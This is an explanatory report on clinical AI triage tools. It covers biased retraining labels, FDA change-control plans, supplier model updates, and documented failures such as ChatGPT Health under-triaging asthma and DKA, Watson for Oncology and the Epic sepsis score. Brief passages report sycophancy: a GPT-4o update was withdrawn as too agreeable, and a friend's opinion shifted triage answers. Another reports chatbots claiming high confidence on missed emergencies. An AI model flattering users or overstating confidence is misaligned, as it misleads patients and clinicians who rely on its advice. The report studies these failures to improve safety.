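|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Emergency | Emergency | Emergency |
| 6 | Not an emergency | Emergency | Emergency |
| 4 | Not an emergency | Not an emergency | Not an emergency |

The records now contain 96 emergencies, of which the model missed six. Its miss rate measured against the reviewers' final decisions is about 6%, although the true rate is 10%. The final decisions miss 4% of emergencies, but their miss rate in the records is zero. An acceptance rate of 40% is plausible because the dermatology physicians gave way about 35% of the time even when they had first answered correctly, and a reviewer who never worked out the right answer is presumably less likely to object.

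Retraining on these labels may help at first, because the six corrections are real. If the next model copied the final decisions perfectly, its true miss rate would fall from 10% to 4%. But the remaining misses would be the kind that reviewers accept, such as heart attacks that feel like indigestion. Reviewers would probably accept them again, and they would again be labeled as correct. The developer would see no recorded misses and have no reason to look further. If the model seemed perfect, reviewers could also become less watchful and catch fewer errors of any new kind.

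An override is also weak evidence that an alert was wrong. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts, of which clinicians had ignored 232. The experts rated only 82 of the 1,000 as neutral or worse, so at least 150 of the ignored alerts were good advice. A developer who treated every override as evidence of a bad alert would have mislabelled about two-thirds or more of the ignored alerts, and would have trained the model to stop giving useful warnings. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses to the alerts unjustified, though a clinician may know things that are not in the notes, such as what the patient can afford.

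When managers reward clinicians for accepting alerts, acceptances are even weaker evidence that the alerts were good. Penda's coaching and comparisons between colleagues were a sensible way to get clinicians to act on good alerts, but after such a campaign, a clinician may accept an alert only to get a better score.

The same problem affects a language model that drafts replies to patients. A doctor who sends a draft unchanged may have agreed with it or may have been in a hurry. If she did not notice that the draft left out the advice to call an ambulance, the developer now has a reply with that omission marked as approved.

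### Keeping the labels independent

The most direct remedy is to take labels from a source that the system did not influence. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless et al., 2026) describes a study at two Nigerian clinics that did this. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after seeing a language model's feedback. Physicians on site saw and treated the same patients, and assessed the plans without knowing which ones had AI assistance. The study also used laboratory tests for common conditions. A developer could afford such labels for only a sample of cases, but a few hundred can be enough to measure how inaccurate the cheaper labels are.

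Outcome labels can also mislead. If the system sends a man to hospital and prompt treatment prevents lasting damage, his recovery could look like evidence that he had no emergency. The label should therefore record the diagnosis that hospital tests confirmed, rather than how well he recovered.

A second remedy is to collect judgments that doctors make without the AI. Recording the doctor's decision before the advice appears provides one in every case, and the doctor still sees the advice. Withholding advice for a random 5% of patients would also provide such judgments, but it would deny those patients a possible benefit, and among 7,500 people with chest tightness it would cover only seven or eight heart attacks.

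These judgments become less independent as clinicians learn from the tool. In Penda's first study, the share of visits rated red on the tool's first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, but did not fall among the others. That is good for patients, but it means the tool had begun to influence even the clinicians' first drafts. A developer should therefore also collect some judgments from clinicians who have never used it.

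The developer also needs a frozen test set that never enters training and whose labels come from independent sources. Otherwise, it would test each new model against labels that an earlier model had influenced. The test cases must also stay private. Wu and colleagues deliberately trained one model on the 30% of NOHARM cases that they had published and gave another the published answers in its instructions. Both models scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the 70% that the researchers had kept private.

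A frozen set goes out of date as guidelines and patients change. The developer can add a new set each year, built in the same way, and keep the old ones for comparison. If a new version agrees more often with reviewers' decisions but does worse on the frozen sets, it has probably learned the reviewers' mistakes, and the developer should not release it.

### What a change control plan contains

Retraining a model changes the device. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer make specified changes without a new submission each time. The manufacturer usually submits the plan with the device. In its guidance, the FDA asks for the plan to have three parts.

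| Part | What it has to cover | Example for a chest-tightness system |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, in enough detail to test it | Retrain twice a year on new cases from the same kinds of clinic |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will gather data, retrain, test against set criteria, and release the update | Use confirmed diagnoses as labels, and release only if the new version misses no more emergencies on the frozen set than the agreed margin allows |
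| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the maker will control the risks | Retraining may lower alarms for older women, so report their miss rate separately |

The protocol also has to explain how the maker will tell users about an update and monitor its performance. The plan cannot change the device's intended use, so a maker could not use it to turn a tool for clinicians into a chatbot for patients. If a new version fails the plan's tests, the maker cannot release it under the plan. To change the tests, the maker generally has to go back to the FDA.

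A retraining plan depends on the quality of its labels. A plan to "retrain on clinicians' final decisions, and release the new version if it agrees with them at least as often as the old one" would be precise and easy to follow, but it would preserve the system's misses that clinicians had accepted, because those misses would be labelled as correct. A reviewer should therefore ask where the labels come from and whether any clinician saw the system's advice before supplying them.

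Software exempt from the device rules doesn't need such a plan. A hospital that buys exempt software can write the same three parts into its contract, along with the right to see the test results before each update.

### When the supplier changes the model

Many products run on another company's general model, which can change even when the product's maker has changed nothing. The supplier may update the model under the same name, alter its safety filters, or retire a version. It may also train the model on new human feedback that the product's maker has never seen. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too agreeable. A similar update could make a clinical tool more likely to endorse a doctor's mistake.

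Korom and colleagues note that Penda can switch its tool to a better or cheaper model because the tool relies on written instructions rather than a specially trained model. But Penda tuned the examples that define a red alert by watching how GPT-4o behaved with real clinicians. Another model, given the same instructions, might raise twice as many red alerts or half as many. Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their results as a benchmark for one moment rather than a lasting estimate of what such tools can do.

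The maker of a regulated device remains responsible for changes to its model, whoever caused them. It has to decide whether the authorised plan covers the new model and, if not, whether the change needs a new submission. Replacing the whole model can alter every answer, so it is much harder to describe and test in advance than retraining on more cases of the same kind. A plan that permits "any later version" would give the FDA little to assess.

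A maker should use a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one, and its contract should require notice of changes and a period when both versions are available. During that period, it can run the frozen test set on the new version, repeat any feedback training of its own, and run the new version in shadow for long enough to check the alarm rate. It should also rerun part of the test set every day, because an unannounced update may first show up as different answers to the same questions. If the supplier retires the old version before the new one has passed, the safest course is to switch the tool off and have clinicians work without it, which the clinic needs to have practised.

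Regulators may not find out about such changes unless companies tell them. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates about their generative devices. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the same publication that vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well but, in her experience, do not always do so. A hospital can guard against this by keeping a few hundred test cases of its own, with answers the vendor has never seen. It can run them whenever the vendor or its supplier announces a change, and at regular intervals in case a change goes unannounced.

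## Documented failures and the step that could have caught each

Tests or leaked documents revealed most of the documented failures of these systems, and few of the failures can be tied to an injured patient. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% but no study that reported a serious adverse event caused by the software. The lack of reported events is weak reassurance, because people would rarely report an omission.

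### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on January 7, 2026. OpenAI says its physicians' feedback covered urgency, the judgment that later went wrong. On a page about its product for clinicians, the company also says the physicians' feedback "directly informed model training".

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began testing the product two days after its launch. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. Three physicians who co-wrote the study set the correct urgency for these 60 cases on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The researchers collected 960 responses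 by sending the product 16 variations of each case. The variations changed the patient's race and sex, and some added an obstacle such as poor insurance or a comment such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious.

Half the vignettes had a single correct triage level. ChatGPT Health gave 64 responses to the emergencies among these. It sent the patient to the emergency department in 31 (48%) and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 (52%). The 48% is the share of correct answers, though it can look like a second failure rate because the paper's abstract gives it in a sentence about failures.

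The product also recommended more care than needed in 65% of its responses to patients who could have stayed at home, mostly by telling them to book an appointment. It told none of them to go to the emergency department, contrary to Tangermann's account of the study.

#### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The 64 responses come from four vignettes, which describe only two illnesses. One is an asthma attack that persists after four doses from an inhaler. The other is diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone who lacks insulin. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, and the other five came from the DKA vignette that included laboratory results.

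A reviewer quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) objected that the product had not really faced 960 tests, because most of the variations barely changed its answers. Sixteen versions of one asthma attack, like rewordings of any case, are still one case. During the review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health triaged them correctly in all 128 responses.

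| Emergencies counted | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma and DKA, as in the headline | 64 | 33 (52%) |
| Those two and the four textbook emergencies | 192 | 33 (17%) |
| All of these except asthma | 160 | 5 (3%) |

The study shows that ChatGPT Health repeatedly told a patient with a worsening asthma attack that a doctor's visit could wait a day or two. Its percentages don't estimate how often the product misses emergencies among real users, because the six illnesses were hand-picked rather than sampled from what people ask about.

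Some of its explanations identified the danger. One called the patient's raised carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but the system still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A rubric that rewards mentioning the warning sign would give this answer credit, so the criterion has to require an urgent referral.

#### OpenAI's objection

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was a "misleading reflection" of how the product performs in real use. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI also said that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, that only a limited number of people could use it, and that it was still improving the model before a wider release.

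The objection describes the test accurately. The prompt required the product to rely only on the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question. The point about limited use is also fair. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports about 40 million daily users of the product, but KIOS gives that number for everyone who asks ChatGPT about health.

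A conversation would not necessarily have produced safer advice. Participants in the Oxford study could talk freely to the chatbots but often left out symptoms. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a product that misses emergencies when given clean clinical information is unlikely to do better with a patient's incomplete account.

#### What happens when the format changes

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the same 60 vignettes. They used one of the 16 variations and changed the wording of the message and how the model had to answer. The next table gives the results for the four asthma and DKA vignettes.

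| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | A letter only | 21% |

These models did better when they had to pick a letter, so the forced choice does not explain the failure in general. The same researchers found the opposite effect in a separate experiment on an asthma case of their own, where GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free-text answers but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. An earlier version of the paper attributed the failure to the test format rather than the models' ability, but the researchers have since narrowed that claim.

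The free-text failures were also milder than a reader might assume from the number. The judges scored every one as "within 24 to 48 hours", but the typical advice was to be seen the same day, and the scale has no level for that. Many answers told the patient with DKA symptoms to check glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if either was high or if checking was impossible. That is reasonable advice for someone who has a meter and reads the whole reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is a test with scripted answers to the model's questions. This would also be the fairest way to examine OpenAI's objection.

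No format got the models to reliably send the patient in the asthma vignette without test results to the emergency department. The six models did so in 4 of 12 responses to the original prompt and in none of the 12 free-text answers to the rewritten message. The three physicians in the original study, citing asthma guidelines, thought the emergency department was the only defensible answer. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team disagreed, because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Four doctors, each of whom worked on one of the two papers, are too few to settle this. If most emergency physicians agree with the original three, all these models share a dangerous fault, but if they are split, the 52% mostly reflects disagreement between doctors.

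#### Newer models

Other tests of newer models cannot show whether the fault is gone, because they used different cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses to respiratory questions, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Even if the 50 responses were independent, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be from about 2% to 19%.

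*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots, when asked, reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged, so users could not have spotted these errors by asking a chatbot how sure it was. Southern's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its free default model now performs about as well on health questions as its frontier models. That claim is based on the company's own evaluations.

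OpenAI has since refined the health feature with feedback from early users and opened it to the wider public, according to Fierce Healthcare. The most informative retest would be to send the same asthma and DKA messages to the released product and answer its questions from a script, which would take little effort.

The earliest step that could have exposed the asthma problem is having specialists rate, before training, which actions a system must not omit. Their ratings would have given the developer a critical item to train and test on if they agreed that this patient needs emergency care, or shown that the label was unsettled if they disagreed. Testing every checkpoint on a set of emergencies that are still getting worse would then have shown how the model handles them. OpenAI may have done some of this and judged the result acceptable.

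#### Reassurance from friends

The study's most quoted statistic after the 52% is an odds ratio of 11.7 for comments from family or friends. It applies only to the borderline vignettes, for which the physicians accepted two adjacent levels of urgency. The recommended level changed in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with such a comment and in 8 of 240 (3.3%) without one. The raw odds ratio is about 4.5, and the 11.7 comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between vignettes.

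The odds ratio covers changes in either direction. The comments included false alarms as well as false reassurance, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Eight of the 40 happened without a comment, so between 13 and 21 of the 32 changes that followed a comment lowered the urgency. Thirty of those 32 stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

In vignettes whose single correct level was urgent or emergency care, under-triage was slightly less common with a comment (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), but the difference could be due to chance. The study shows that an irrelevant opinion can change a borderline answer, but it provides no evidence that a friend's reassurance made ChatGPT Health miss an emergency. A developer could test for this by adding friends' opinions to the matched emergencies used to check for sycophancy.

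#### Crisis messages

ChatGPT can display a banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each with and without medical test results. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses (18%), the total of the counts for each scenario in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

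For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger. The researchers also describe the banner as inverted relative to risk, because it appeared less often for patients who had a method in mind. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method, 23 of 96 to those with active thoughts and no method, and 2 of 32 to the patient with passive thoughts. These totals support that description only weakly, and with so few scenarios it is safer to call the banner erratic.

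The banner is part of the platform rather than the model's reply, so physicians who rated replies may never have judged it. Testing the whole product with pairs of messages that differ only in an irrelevant detail would have caught the problem.

### Watson for Oncology

Clinicians shaped IBM's Watson for Oncology more directly than they shaped ChatGPT Health. It suggested treatments for cancer patients, and IBM sold it to hospitals in several countries during the 2010s. Specialists at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, trained it by showing how they would treat particular patients. They mostly gave example answers rather than judging the system's outputs, so the method was a forerunner of human feedback training.

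In 2018, Ross and Swetlitz described internal IBM documents in the STAT article *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments*. According to the documents, Watson was trained on invented cases, ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and on the views of a few specialists for each cancer. In one example, the system suggested treating a man who had lung cancer and severe bleeding with a drug combination that included bevacizumab, which carries a warning about serious bleeding.

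The hospital said it believed this suggestion came from a test and was not for a real patient. The article did not identify anyone the product had harmed. IBM replied that it had improved the product in response to client feedback and new evidence, with 11 software releases in the previous year.

Studies in other countries mostly measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors, which doesn't show how often it was right. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, found that a tumour board in India had chosen an option the system recommended or listed for consideration in 93% of 638 cases. On the same measure, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology*, found 66% agreement for colon cancer at a Korean hospital. The gap may reflect differences in cancer type as well as local practice.

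A developer could have found the weakness while collecting the specialists' judgments. If doctors from several countries had independently recommended treatments for the same cases, their disagreements would have shown which of the judgments used to train Watson reflected one hospital's habits rather than general medical practice. To protect the bleeding patient, the developer would instead have needed a list of severe harms that no treatment plan may include.

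### Bromide in place of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the clearest injury, to a 60-year-old man who came to a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. His blood bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

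The physicians never saw his conversation, so nobody knows what he asked or what warnings he got. Based on the timing, they think he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. That makes the man's account plausible, though he may have asked about something else, such as cleaning products, where replacing chloride with bromide can make sense.

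OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, which state that its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating illness. But the man was changing his diet and may not have thought of it as treatment, so he may not have thought the terms applied to his question.

OpenAI trained both models on general raters' comparisons of answers. According to OpenAI, its physician programme had been running for two years by January 2026, so it started after the company released both models. A medical panel would not necessarily have helped. "What can replace chloride?" looks like a chemistry question, so a developer who gives clinicians only medical conversations to review would never show it to them. The missed step was therefore the choice of cases to review. A developer can ask clinicians and poison centres for everyday questions that can be read in more than one way, where a correct answer to one reading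 is dangerous under another, and reward the model for asking what the substance is for.

### A health assistant that failed its own test

*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* describes a failure that validation caught. The researchers tested a Personal Health Assistant, which tells patients to seek immediate care, arrange a routine follow-up or look after themselves. At least three physicians rated each simulated case, and their ratings served as the reference standard. No other human judgments are known to have played a part, so the case provides no evidence about feedback in training.

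The researchers had set limits in advance, and the upper end of each 95% confidence interval had to stay below them.

| Error | Cases | Rate | Upper end of interval | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case under-triaged | 28 of 406 | 6.9% | 9.8% | 5% | Failed |
| Non-urgent case under-triaged | 56 of 305 | 18.4% | 23.2% | 15% | Failed |
| Over-triage | 40 of 364 | 11.0% | 14.7% | 30% | Passed |

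To pass the first test, the assistant could have under-triaged no more than about 11 of the 406 urgent cases. It over-triaged well below the limit, so the obvious first fix is to make it recommend more urgent care and then test it again on new cases. No real patient followed its advice. Failing the limits gave the developer a reason to hold it back, whereas an average over all the cases would have hidden the problem.

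*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a general-purpose model in Japanese and found a fault like ChatGPT Health's. The model repeatedly failed to give suitably urgent advice for high-risk symptoms. Reducing the randomness of its answers made them more reproducible, but the under-triage persisted.

### The Epic sepsis score

The Epic sepsis score estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals, fitted the score to about 405,000 past patient encounters. Clinicians influenced it only through the records of those encounters, which contain their orders and diagnoses. Nobody rated the score's answers during training, so it is a useful comparison with systems trained with human feedback.

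In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The score missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Only 183 alerts were for patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, so under 3% of the alerts could have led to earlier antibiotics. The study did not measure whether the score harmed anyone.

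When researchers tested Epic's sepsis score, it ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported. Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the score, but moving the alert threshold could not have improved this ranking. Epic later revised the score and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, which can improve the ranking. Independent tests on past records from other hospitals would have exposed the gap before the score came into wide use.

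### Which failures involve feedback training

| Case | Human feedback known to have shaped it | Failure | Earliest step that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, asthma and DKA | Physicians' judgments, including on urgency | Told patients to wait 24 to 48 hours | Rating required actions before training |
| ChatGPT Health, crisis banner | None known for the banner | Appeared erratically | Testing the whole product with matched messages |
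| Watson for Oncology | Example treatments from one hospital's specialists | Unsafe suggestions, one hospital's preferences | Collecting judgments from several hospitals |
| Bromide | General raters' comparisons | Probably suggested bromide without a warning | Choosing cases that do not look medical |
| Personal Health Assistant | None known in training | Exceeded its limits for under-triage | Validation, which caught it |
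| Epic sepsis score | None | Missed two-thirds of sepsis cases | Testing on other hospitals' records |

Watson for Oncology is the strongest example of clinicians' input failing. The system learned what expert specialists taught it, but they taught it too few cases, from too narrow a view of medicine. More training on the same specialists' preferences would have made it copy their practice more closely without making it safer for patients in Korea.

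ChatGPT Health's advice on asthma is weaker evidence that feedback can do damage. The model still made the error after training on physicians' feedback about urgency, so that feedback was insufficient, at least by the standard of the study's three physicians. But the model may have been worse before that training, and nobody outside OpenAI has compared the two versions. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew is better evidence, though it was not a medical failure.

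The bromide case and the crisis banner show only that human feedback did not cover the problem. Raters can correct only what they are shown, and they probably never saw the bromide question or the banner. Better rubrics or more careful doctors would not have helped, but a wider search for dangerous situations might have. We cannot tell whether the Personal Health Assistant's failure had the same cause without knowing how its makers trained it.
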